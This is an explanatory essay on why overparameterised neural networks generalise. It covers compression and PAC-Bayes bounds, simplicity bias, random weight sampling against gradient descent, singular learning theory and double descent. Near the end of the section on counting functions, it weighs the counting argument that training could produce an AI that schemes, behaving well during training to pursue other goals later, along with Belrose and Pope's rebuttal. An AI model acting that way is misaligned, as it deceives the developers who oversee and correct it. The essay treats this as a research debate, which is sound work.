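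Networks that fit random labels cannot be compressed this way. A labelling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 166,000 bits, or 20.3 KB, and almost no random labelling has a much shorter description, because there are far fewer short files than labellings. Anyone who has the images can recover the labels from a network that fits them, so the network must need about 166,000 bits too. Its allowance is then at least 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network whose true gap is 90%. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) gives this argument and confirms it in experiments, where the bound for shuffled labels was 100% at every level of compression.

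### The PAC-Bayes bound

In 1999 David McAllester proved a bound for a probability distribution Q over functions instead of a single function. The prior P must still be fixed in advance, but Q may depend on the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1))

where E_Q averages over functions drawn from Q, and

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h))

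This last quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from the prior. If Q puts all its probability on one function h, the KL term is ln(1/P(h)), and the result is nearly the countable-hypothesis bound.

A wider Q has a smaller KL term. Suppose a model has a single 32-bit weight, the prior gives all 2³² values equal probability, and only the first five bits affect the error. If Q is spread evenly over the 2²⁷ values that share the same first five bits, the KL term is 5 ln 2, compared with 32 ln 2 if Q is concentrated on one value. The bound is therefore smaller for solutions whose weights can change without raising the error.

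Q can also be the prior restricted to the functions that fit the training data. The KL term is then ln(1/p), where p is the total prior probability of those functions. In the three-bit example, eight of the 256 functions fit the five known answers, so if all 256 are equally probable under the prior, p is 1/32 and the KL term is ln 32. If the prior comes from drawing a network's weights at random, p is the probability that a random draw fits the data.

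### Bounds for image networks

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for overparameterised deep networks in 2017. They searched for a wide Q around a solution found by stochastic gradient descent, and bounded the error at 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues compressed trained networks and bounded the error on ImageNet at 96.5%, slightly below the 99.9% error of random guessing.

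In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues built compression into the training. They wrote the network's D weights as

θ = θ₀ + Aw

where θ₀ is a random starting point, A is a fixed random matrix and w is a list of only d numbers, which are all that training adjusts. Anyone with the same random seed can recreate θ₀ and A, so only w needs describing. The method rounds each entry of w to one of a few levels and uses shorter codes for the more common levels. Any choice made after seeing the data also adds to the description, so picking the best of eight training settings costs three bits.

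For CIFAR-10, 3,500 numbers with seven levels each took 1.2 KB. The error bounds on three data sets were:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 46% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed before seeing data | 11.6% | 58.2% | 93.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the data | 1.4% | 16.6% | 40.9% |

The 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 is the best-known of these results. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the training images, centred the prior on that network, and computed the bound on the other 20%. This is valid because the prior didn't depend on those remaining images. But they got the best bound by making no further changes to the network, so it is little more than the error on 10,000 held-out images plus an allowance for chance. They acknowledge this and argue that only a prior fixed before seeing any data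 can help to explain generalisation.

On that standard the CIFAR-10 result is 58.2%, well below the 90% error of guessing but far above the 14% test error of Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network. The formula for file sizes allows a gap of about 26 percentage points at 1.2 KB. The remaining 32 points or so must be training error, so the compressed network gets about a third of its training images wrong.

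The bounds are more informative when used to compare networks. Lotfi and colleagues trained a convolutional and a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, each with about 500,000 weights. The convolutional network compressed better and had the better bound. When they shuffled the pixels of the images, the fully connected network had the better bound. Unlike a VC bound, a compression bound can reflect how well a network's architecture suits the data.

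### Bounds for language models

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual next token. This loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, capped the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a little uniform guessing. They obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained large language models, including models with nearly a billion parameters. Larger models had better bounds.

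These bounds counted whole documents as examples, because the tokens within a document depend on one another. But language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the bounds required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which badly damaged their performance. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counted tokens instead. At each position, it kept the preceding text fixed and compared the actual loss with the average loss when the next token is redrawn. Given the preceding text, each difference has an expected value of zero, and counterparts of Hoeffding's inequality apply to sums of such differences. With so many more examples, milder compression is enough, and the method gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which writes good text.

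Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied how such bounds change as models grow. They used the Pythia models, starting at 70 million parameters, with about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best ratio for a given computing budget. Their bound on the gap is

C ln V + S√C + √(2C) + quantisation loss

Here C is the length of the model's description per training token, V is the number of possible tokens, and S measures how much the loss varies between tokens. The quantisation loss is the increase in training loss from storing the weights in a few bits each. In a typical case with three bits per weight and 50,000 possible tokens, C is about 0.1. The four terms come to about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, so the gap is at most about 1.8. Adding this to the training loss of about 2 gives a bound of 3.8. A loss of 2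 corresponds to choosing among seven equally likely tokens, while a loss of 3.8 corresponds to choosing among 45 and guessing corresponds to choosing among all 50,000.

The bound tightens as the models grow, because the training loss, the variation in loss and the quantisation loss all fall. But the two largest terms depend only on C and V, and C stays constant if the number of bits per weight and the ratio of tokens to parameters are fixed. Finzi and colleagues measured the description in another way to show that it could shrink relative to the data.

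A sender and a receiver can start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits each token in a code built from the model's current predictions, and then both train their models on it. By the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model. The number of bits sent, minus the number the final model would need to encode the same text, is an upper limit on the information in the model. In the Pythia models, this limit grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so the limit per token fell as the models got larger. At the sizes tested, the resulting bounds were looser than those from storing the weights at four bits, but Finzi and colleagues predict from their curves that this measure will give the shorter description at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

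In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Computing it required no test data, yet its correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.92, a much better result than norm-based measures achieved in earlier comparisons. However, the guarantee they derive from it is vacuous. It includes the length of a description of how the examples were split into training and test sets, and this term alone makes the guarantee too weak to rule out a network that fits every training example and gets every test example wrong.

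### Whether the old tools explain generalisation

Wilson, who co-wrote most of these papers, argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". In his view, PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds succeed where VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail, and the tools for countable-hypothesis bounds date back to 1984. Zhang and colleagues proposed in a 2021 version of their paper that any good measure of generalisation should distinguish natural data from randomised data. Wilson replies that description length does this and also gives the precise sense in which huge networks can be simple.

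The countable-hypothesis bound applies to networks that can fit any labels. It is less certain that the bound explains why these networks generalise, and critics have raised several objections.

**A guarantee for a compressed copy of a network doesn't automatically cover the original.** Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, that compressibility is informative in itself, and that the recent language-model bounds don't need such drastic compression. The last point is fair, although Finzi and colleagues' bound still covers a version of the model with rounded weights and smoothed predictions. The first point is much weaker for the 58.2% bound on CIFAR-10, because the compressed network gets about a third of its training images wrong, while an ordinary network gets none wrong.

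Zhang and Louis examined this kind of bound as the training set grew. The compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error, while the KL term hardly changed. They concluded that the bound mainly reflects how well the network was compressed, not how the original network generalises.

PAC-Bayes bounds raise a similar problem, since they cover functions drawn from a distribution Q rather than the trained network itself. Wilson points out that Q can put all its probability on a single network. Another option is to start with a wide Q and then transfer the bound to the trained network, but Nagarajan and Kolter proved that an error bound of this type is close to 100% in their linear example, where the true error is tiny.

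The bounds are loose. Wilson calls them surprisingly tight and cites 16.6%, without mentioning that the prior was trained on most of the data. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues reviewed 14 such published results in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025). In 13 of them, testing the network on the data not used for the prior gave a better guarantee. As of November 2026, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

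Wilson also argues that larger models can have tighter bounds. The language-model results support this, but the 2022 paper on image networks, which he cites as support, found the opposite. Wider networks compressed by a larger factor, but their total description still got longer, and the best bound came from a network with slightly more parameters than training examples.

A function's description length depends on the programming language used to describe it. Wilson replies that a translator between two languages typically takes at most a few kilobytes, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. But it matters for small data sets. One extra kilobyte would raise the allowance for the CIFAR-10 network from 0.26 to 0.35.

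The most serious objection seems to be that the bound doesn't explain why training found a compressible function. Picard-Weibel and colleagues proved that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how the prior distributes its weight over levels of training error. To guarantee an error of 1.5% with 60,000 examples, one standard bound requires the prior to put a weight of at least 5 × 10⁻¹² on functions with a training error of at most 1.65%. Random guessing on MNIST does this well with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even a prior that already sorted the digits into 20 pure clusters, and only guessed each cluster's label, would give such functions a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. A good bound therefore requires a prior that already favours good functions, and they conclude that PAC-Bayes "witnesses" generalisation without explaining it. They credit the success of the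 2022 bounds to the idea of compression.

This criticism is compatible with much of what Wilson says, since his explanation also relies on a preference for short descriptions that happens to suit real data. But it means that the explanation for generalisation has to come from the networks and the data rather than from the theorem. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain why trained language models have low complexity. Wilson suggests that compressible solutions take up more of the space of possible weights in larger networks, but calls the reason for these networks' stronger preference for such solutions an open question.

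Zhang and Louis prefer a PAC-Bayes bound that takes its prior from the network itself and depends on the probability that random weights fit the training data. In their tests with two-class versions of three image data sets, this bound was fairly tight, ranked the data sets correctly by difficulty and followed the fall in error as the training set grew. It doesn't depend on the training method, so it can't show how gradient descent affects generalisation. They also had to approximate the probability with a Gaussian process, which leaves out how networks learn new features from data.

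## Why training tends to find simple functions

The guarantees for compressed networks depend on a prior that already favours good functions, but the theorems give no reason why such a prior should exist. The network itself may supply one, because random weights produce some functions far more often than others. Suppose the common functions are simple, and training picks among the functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to how common they are. A network that can represent almost any function would then still tend to learn a simple one.

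There is good evidence that many standard networks tend to compute simple functions when their weights are chosen at random. Researchers disagree more about how closely training resembles a random draw.

### Simple functions take up more of weight space

The parameter-function map sends many settings of the weights to the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged, and if a unit's output weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value. A function that needs only a few of the units leaves the other weights almost unconstrained, so it can take up a large share of weight space.

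Even a single unit with random weights is more likely to compute some functions than others. One example is a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 functions of two bits, so each would have a probability of 6.25% if all were equally likely. When w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, each of the two constant functions has a probability of 27%, while the function that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 has a probability of 2%. The distribution depends heavily on the set-up. If the inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the probability of each constant function drops to 8%.

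For a larger network, let P(f) be the probability that random weights compute the function f. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that, for ReLU networks with a string of bits as input, P(f) obeys an approximate upper limit:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here a and b are constants, and K(f) measures the complexity of f by how well a standard compression method shortens the string of f's outputs for all possible inputs. K(f) is a practical stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity.

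Algorithmic information theory gives a reason to expect such a limit. The rule that turns weights into a function is short and fixed, so most of the information in a complex function has to come from the weights. Many of their digits must then be right at the same time, which is unlikely when the weights are drawn at random. Complex functions must therefore be rare, but simple functions can be rare too. For example, the single unit can't compute "exactly one input is 1", even though that function is very simple.

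### Weakening the preference for simplicity

A network that favours simple functions and generalises well might generalise for some other reason. Testing this requires changing that preference without changing expressivity, which is difficult with ReLU networks because P(f) hardly depends on how one draws the weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, therefore used tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function. When a deep tanh network has large weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Physicists call this regime chaotic, and random networks in it compute more irregular functions.

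Mingard and colleagues used networks with ten layers of 40 units that took seven bits as input. There are 128 such inputs and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, ways to label them with 0s and 1s, and the network can represent every one. They drew the initial weights from a Gaussian distribution, varied its width, σ_w, from 1 to 8, and estimated P(f), the probability that random weights produce the function f, from 100 million draws. They chose target functions of different complexity, trained each network on 64 of the inputs until it made no training errors, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target.

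Networks with σ_w = 1 predicted simple targets well, but their test error rose with the complexity of the target. Networks with σ_w = 8 had much higher test error on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. The networks with σ_w = 1 usually returned a function simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 usually returned a more complex one.

It is surprising that σ_w = 8 does so much harm, because Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as probable there as the average function. But complex functions are far more numerous, since the number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as 2ᴷ. The probability of getting *some* function of complexity K is therefore about 2ᴷ times the probability of each. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. This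 is close to what random draws gave at σ_w = 1.

If P(f) falls even slightly more slowly, for example as 2^(−0.9K), the cancellation fails. A function 100 bits more complex than another is then 2⁹⁰ times less probable, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions of that complexity, so as a group they are about 1,000 times as probable. At σ_w = 8, random weights almost always gave complex functions, and training did not overcome this.

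Mingard and colleagues also restricted expressivity directly. Using 100 training inputs this time, they set a limit on complexity, discarded every trained network whose function exceeded it, and gradually raised the limit. They compared these networks with an unbiased learner that picks any fitting function below the limit with equal probability. When the limit was lower than the target's complexity, the learners typically couldn't fit the training data. Above that point, the unbiased learner's error grew in proportion to the limit, much as one would expect from the classical bound for a finite class. The error of the networks with σ_w = 1, which strongly prefer simple functions, hardly changed. In 10,000 runs, none of them returned a function with a complexity above about 70, so allowing such functions made no difference.

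Changing the initial weights changes the course of gradient descent as well as P(f), as it did in the product-form linear models, so the higher test error could have come from the training. Mingard and colleagues have a good answer to this for the seven-bit networks. If training were a random draw from the functions that fit m examples, the chance of ending with f would be, averaged over training sets, roughly proportional to

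P(f) · (1 − ε(f))ᵐ

where ε(f) is the fraction of all inputs that f gets wrong. The second factor is the probability that f survives the training examples. For instance, a function that is wrong on 10% of the inputs fits 64 random examples about once in 850 attempts. Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity, estimated both factors without training anything, and compared the result with what stochastic gradient descent actually returned. The predicted and observed distributions of complexity agreed well at both σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8, for several targets and sizes of training set.

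The evidence from images is less direct, because these systems were too large for the researchers to calculate what a random draw would return. They trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Test error rose with σ_w and with the number of layers, and random networks with a larger σ_w had more intricate decision boundaries. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, the networks with a stronger preference for simplicity lost some of their advantage. These results fit the account from the Boolean networks.

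Mingard and colleagues limit their explanation to why highly expressive networks generalise at all. They treat the further gains from better architectures and training methods as a separate problem. They think gradient descent contributes to those gains, probably by learning useful features of the data.

### Drawing weights at random instead of training

The most direct way to separate the architecture's contribution from the optimiser's is to draw random weights until the network fits the training data. Any generalisation beyond chance must then come from the architecture and the distribution the weights are drawn from.

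Earlier findings suggested that the choice of optimiser matters little. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained one image network with eleven gradient methods and two gradient-free methods, and all thirteen generalised far better than a linear model. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) lists further evidence, including that gradient descent generalises without the randomness of small batches and that even untrained language models favour simple outputs.

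In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew weights at random until the network fitted the training examples, a method they call guess and check. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to tell apart two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, given between 2 and 32 training examples. It was expressive enough to generalise badly, since they also found weights that fitted all the training images and misclassified 10,000 test images. Yet random drawing reached a test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent. They proposed that solutions that generalise well take up much more of weight space than solutions that generalise badly, which they call the volume hypothesis.

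The training sets were so small because the number of random draws needed grows exponentially with the number of training examples. A function that labels 32 images by coin toss has about a one in four billion chance of getting them all right. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that change weights at random and keep improvements. The resulting networks also generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, but Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments don't test the volume hypothesis directly.

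Chiang and colleagues also compared only networks with a similar loss, measured after rescaling the weights of every layer. They rescaled because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without offsets by ten makes its outputs larger without changing its labels, and lowers the loss if the labels are right. In the slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that gradient descent would do much better without this matching, because random drawing mostly finds solutions with a higher loss.

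Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced much of the agreement to the starting weights. Weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for this network. As soon as it gets the training labels right, its outputs are already large, the loss is close to zero and the gradients nearly vanish. Training therefore stops early, with the decision boundary still close to some of the examples. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart from 16 examples:

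| Method | Starting weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random drawing | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Standard scale | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights has no effect on random drawing here, because multiplying them by ten changes no labels. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from randomly drawn networks that already fitted the data, and training improved almost all of them.

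Guessing would get 50% right on this task. Random drawing added about 33 percentage points, and properly initialised gradient descent added about another 13. The architecture thus accounts for most of the improvement over chance, but the optimiser removed more than three quarters of the remaining errors. These figures are for a training set of 16 images, and nobody can run the comparison on training sets of ordinary size.

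Mingard and colleagues found that larger starting weights make random functions more complex in tanh networks. In Peleg and Hein's ReLU networks, larger starting weights leave the distribution of random functions unchanged, but gradient descent still does worse. Poor starting weights can therefore worsen results through either the parameter-function map or the training.

### Width and depth

If good solutions took up a larger share of weight space in larger networks, this would explain why those networks often generalise better. Chiang and colleagues reported that drawing weights at random gave better results in wider networks. Peleg and Hein attributed this result to how Chiang and colleagues had matched the losses. They argued that rescaling by the size of the weights isn't comparable between networks of different widths, and they found the opposite trend with a measure based on how sharply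 the output responds to the input.

Peleg and Hein avoided the problem by comparing plain test accuracy, for three architectures on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As the networks got wider, gradient descent improved, while the accuracy of random drawing and the probability that a random network fitted the data stayed about the same. They concluded that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser, which found solutions whose boundary lay further from the examples. With more layers, random drawing did worse, and gradient descent did worse or stayed level. They attributed this to the architecture because both methods followed a similar trend. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the data by chance. They used only a few dozen training images, so the result is little evidence about the value of depth when data are plentiful, and they don't claim that depth is harmful in general.

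Theorems from 2025 answer the question for matrix factorisation, where a product of two or more matrices fills the gaps in a table. Drawing the matrices at random works less well as they get wider, and is provably inferior to gradient descent in this setting, but it improves as the number of matrices grows.

The properties of random matrices make both results plausible. Each entry of the table is a sum of products of random weights, with as many terms as the matrices are wide. When there are very many terms, the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. The known entries then carry no information about the missing ones, so a random table that matches the known entries is no better than a guess elsewhere. But when many random matrices are multiplied together, each multiplication stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound until a few directions dominate.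 The product is then close to a table of low rank, which is what the problem requires.

Depth thus makes random functions simpler in matrix factorisation but more complex in Mingard and colleagues' chaotic tanh networks. There may be no general rule about which changes to an architecture strengthen its bias towards simple functions. The results on width are stronger evidence that the optimiser matters, since gradient descent does better than random drawing in wide models in both the experiments and the theorems.

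### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which treats the unevenness of weight space mathematically. The mathematician Daniel Murfet explains in episode *31* (2024) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that ordinary statistical theory assumes that different parameters always give different models. The word "singular" refers to neural networks' violation of this assumption.

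The central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which describes how quickly the share of weight space with a loss within ε of the best value shrinks as ε goes to zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this share is proportional to ε^λ. Suppose a model has a single weight w and the loss near its best setting is w². The weights with a loss below 0.0001 then run from −0.01 to 0.01. If the loss is w⁴ instead, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, a range ten times as wide. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. In an ordinary model with p parameters, λ is p/2, so 2λ can be read as an effective number of parameters. In a neural network, 2λ can be much smaller than p and can differ from one solution to another.

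The theory assumes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over the weights and multiplies it by how well each setting explains the data. After m examples, only settings within roughly 1/m of the best loss still have appreciable probability, and their share of weight space is about m^(−λ). With 10,000 examples, a solution with λ = 1 is about 10,000 times as probable as an equally good solution with λ = 2. Among equally good solutions, those with fewer effective parameters (lower λ) therefore become relatively more probable as the data grow. Their expected error is also lower, because the excess over the best achievable loss is approximately λ/m.

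Supporters have sometimes presented this as the reason neural networks generalise. Jesse Hoogland titled an essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, and the published summary of his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) also credits generalisation to this kind of redundancy among weights. A commenter on the essay asked what the theory adds to VC dimension, which already ignores redundant parameters because it depends only on the functions in a class. One answer is that VC dimension is a single number for the whole class, whereas λ can differ between solutions within it.

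Skalse objects in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that nothing in the theory makes solutions with a low λ simple. His example is a polynomial of degree 4 with 15 parameters, fitted to a single data point, (1, 1). The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is the product of two others, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is the product of five. He argues that x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler functions through the point, because more of the parameters can vary without changing the function, so the learner would favour it.

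The example doesn't quite work, because λ is 5/2 for both the constant function 1 and x⁴. Getting the constant function means setting the first parameter to 1 and putting a zero in each of the four products, which leaves ten parameters free. Getting x⁴ means setting the constant term to zero, putting a zero in each of three products and making the last product equal 1, which also leaves ten degrees of freedom. Murfet replied in the comments that he was at first unsure which function had the lower λ, but he accepted that some model must behave as Skalse describes.

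One such model is f(x) = u³ + (1 − u³)x⁴, with a single parameter u. Every value of u fits the point (1, 1). The function is x⁴ at u = 0 and the constant 1 at u = 1. Because u³ is flat near zero, the values of u that bring the coefficients within 0.001 of those of x⁴ cover an interval of length 0.2. The values that come equally close to the constant function cover about 0.0007, which is 300 times less. The learning coefficient is 1/6 for x⁴ and 1/2 for the constant. The theory therefore applies and favours the more complicated function, so Skalse's general point stands.

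Murfet's reply separates two problems. One is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, and he thinks the theory comes close to solving it, subject to some technical questions. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. He agrees that the theory doesn't answer this, and that some expository writing had led readers to think it did. He does claim that it reduces the problem to a more definite one. For weights drawn from the Bayesian distribution, the expected error is about

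L₀ + (λ + ν)/m

where L₀ is the loss of the solution and ν measures how much the fit varies among the weights that remain plausible. What needs explaining is then why all three quantities are small for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepts that this reduction is useful, but expects more from studying the parameter-function map directly.

*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* disputes Skalse's claim that the theory ignores the parameter-function map. The map determines λ, and Skalse's own example depends on this. The two positions are compatible. The theorems hold for every suitable map, including bad ones, so they don't by themselves show whether a particular network favours simple functions, but calculating λ for that network does use its map. Skalse and Liam Carroll, a colleague of Murfet, both expect low λ and simplicity to go together in real neural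 networks, and regard the polynomial as a pathological case.

The theory's main results also hold as the amount of data goes to infinity, while the puzzle concerns networks with little data for their size. In addition, the theory describes Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. Skalse doesn't see this as a concern because he regards the two as similar in practice. Peleg and Hein's experiments give some reason to doubt that, since properly initialised gradient descent did much better than sampling from the weights that fit the training data.

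### Training as a search for short programs

So far, "simple" has meant compressible, or needing few effective parameters. In 2026, Zach Furman proposed a more ambitious reading, in which deep learning works because training performs a rough but workable search for short programs that explain the data. He defines a program as a computation built from small steps that each use only a few inputs. The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, which considers all programs that agree with the data and gives shorter ones more weight, but no computer can carry it out.

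The best evidence comes from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. In one well-known experiment, a small network of the kind used in language models learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. It trained on about 30% of the possible pairs, with a penalty on large weights. The network soon got all of these right while doing no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly perfect within a few thousand steps. Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the weights in 2023 and found that the network had arranged the numbers around circles and was adding angles with trigonometric identities. This method works for every pair without storing each answer separately.

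In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues found that an image network similarly builds detectors for whole objects from detectors for their parts. Its car detectors combine the outputs of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, and the network uses the same early edge detectors to recognise many different objects.

Furman discusses several objections, and they seem serious:

- Such clear cases are rare. Most of what goes on inside large networks has resisted this kind of analysis. Furman replies that a computer chip would look just as disorderly to someone who measured its transistors one by one, although it certainly runs programs. This shows that disorder isn't evidence against hidden programs, but it isn't evidence for them either.
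- Nobody has defined what it means for a set of weights to contain a program. Programs are discrete, while one can move smoothly from the weights of one network to those of another, and there is no obvious place on the way where one program ends and the next begins. Without a definition, the hypothesis is hard to test.
- Searching for short programs is extremely slow in general, so an account of training as program search also has to explain how gradient descent avoids the cost.

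If training is a search for short programs, it sometimes misses very short ones. One example is the program that outputs 1 if an odd number of bits in some hidden subset of the input are 1. For 50-bit inputs without noise, solving linear equations recovers the subset from about 60 examples. But every wrong guess about the subset is equally unhelpful, so the gradient contains almost no information about which way to go, and standard gradient training can need exponentially many examples.

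The addition experiment also shows that training does not always reach the simpler solution first. The network memorised the training pairs long before it found the general method. An explanation based only on how much of weight space each solution occupies does not account for this order.

### Counting functions and counting weights

On all of these accounts, training is more likely to find some of the functions that fit the data than others. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, 64 labelled inputs leave 2⁶⁴ possible functions, one for each labelling of the other 64. If each were equally likely, the chance of getting at least 90% of the unseen inputs right would be about one in 220 billion. Their unbiased learner did exactly as badly as this implies, but the networks with σ_w = 1 did far better on simple targets. If all the functions that fit the data were equally likely, expressive networks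 would nearly always overfit, and they do not.

In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope used this failure against an argument that advanced AI might scheme, meaning that it behaves well during training because this helps it pursue some other goal later. The argument, one of several Joe Carlsmith examined in a 2023 report, is that many different goals would give a system a reason to behave well in training, while comparatively few amount to wanting what the developers intended. If training selects only for good behaviour, it seems more likely to produce one of the many scheming goals. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise, because functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere vastly outnumber those that succeed. Since networks do generalise, they concluded that such counts are no evidence for scheming.

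Defenders of the counting argument can answer that the overfitting version should weight each function by how readily training reaches it, which depends on the function's share of weight space and on the optimiser. This weighted count no longer predicts overfitting, because simple functions count for so much more. It might still favour scheming if many scheming goals are simple or easy for training to reach.

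This reply preserves the form of the argument but leaves it much weaker. Belrose and Pope are right that an unweighted count of possibilities supports no conclusion about training. The number of possibilities can still matter once weights are included, as it did in the networks with σ_w = 8. For seven-bit functions, Mingard and colleagues could estimate both the number of functions at each level of complexity and the weight of each. Nobody has comparable estimates for the goals of an AI system, so a weighted count can't yet show whether scheming is likely.

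## What happens to test error as a model grows past the point of fitting its data

A model reaches the interpolation threshold when it is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. In many experiments, test error peaks near this threshold and then falls again as the model grows, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This pattern, called double descent, differs from the classical U-shaped curve, on which test error would keep rising past the threshold.

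### Early sightings and experiments

Researchers had observed the peak in test error before the term "double descent" was coined. *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (2026) cites a 1989 physics paper on learning Boolean functions and a 1998 paper on a linear classifier, both of which used the exact fit with the smallest weights. In 2018 Stefano Spigler and colleagues found a closely related transition in neural networks.

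Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named the pattern in 2019 and showed that it also occurs in other kinds of model, including linear regression and decision trees. In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar repeated several of these experiments with 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. In one, the model was a weighted sum of waves of the form cos(v·x), each with its own random v, and training adjusted only the weights. As the number of waves grew, test error fell, rose to a peak when there were as many waves as training examples, and then fell again.

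According to *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues showed that test error can fall, rise and fall again as training continues, not only as the model grows. More recently, *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reported double descent as image-generating networks grow.

The peak doesn't always appear. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) describes networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST without explicit regularisation, that showed only the second descent. Once the training error was negligible, the test error fell steadily as the networks got wider.

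### Why the error peaks

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) works out the whole test error curve for linear regression. In its simplest case, every input x has p independent features with mean zero and variance 1. The answer is β·x plus noise of variance s², where the true weights β have squared length r². There are n training examples, so there are g = p/n features per example.

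If g is below 1, least squares determines the weights uniquely. If g is above 1, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the learner takes the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm, which gradient descent also finds when it starts from zero. The excess error is the average squared difference between the prediction and β·x. Because the features are independent and have variance 1, it equals the squared distance between the learned weights and β. For large n and p it is

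s²g/(1 − g)  if g < 1

r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1)  if g > 1

Below the threshold, all the error comes from noise. Each feature has a list of n values, one per training example, and least squares can estimate the feature's weight using only the part of this list that can't be built from the other features' lists. Those lists span p − 1 of the n dimensions, so the squared length of the remaining part is about n − p. Noise then shifts the estimated weight by a random amount with variance s²/(n − p). Summing over the p weights gives s²p/(n − p), which equals s²g/(1 − g).

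Above the threshold, the learner also misses part of the signal. The smallest exact fit is always a combination of the n training inputs, so without noise it recovers only the part of β that lies in the n-dimensional space they span. A random n-dimensional subspace of p-dimensional space contains, on average, a fraction n/p of r², the squared length of β. The missing part therefore has an average squared length of r²(1 − n/p), or r²(1 − 1/g).

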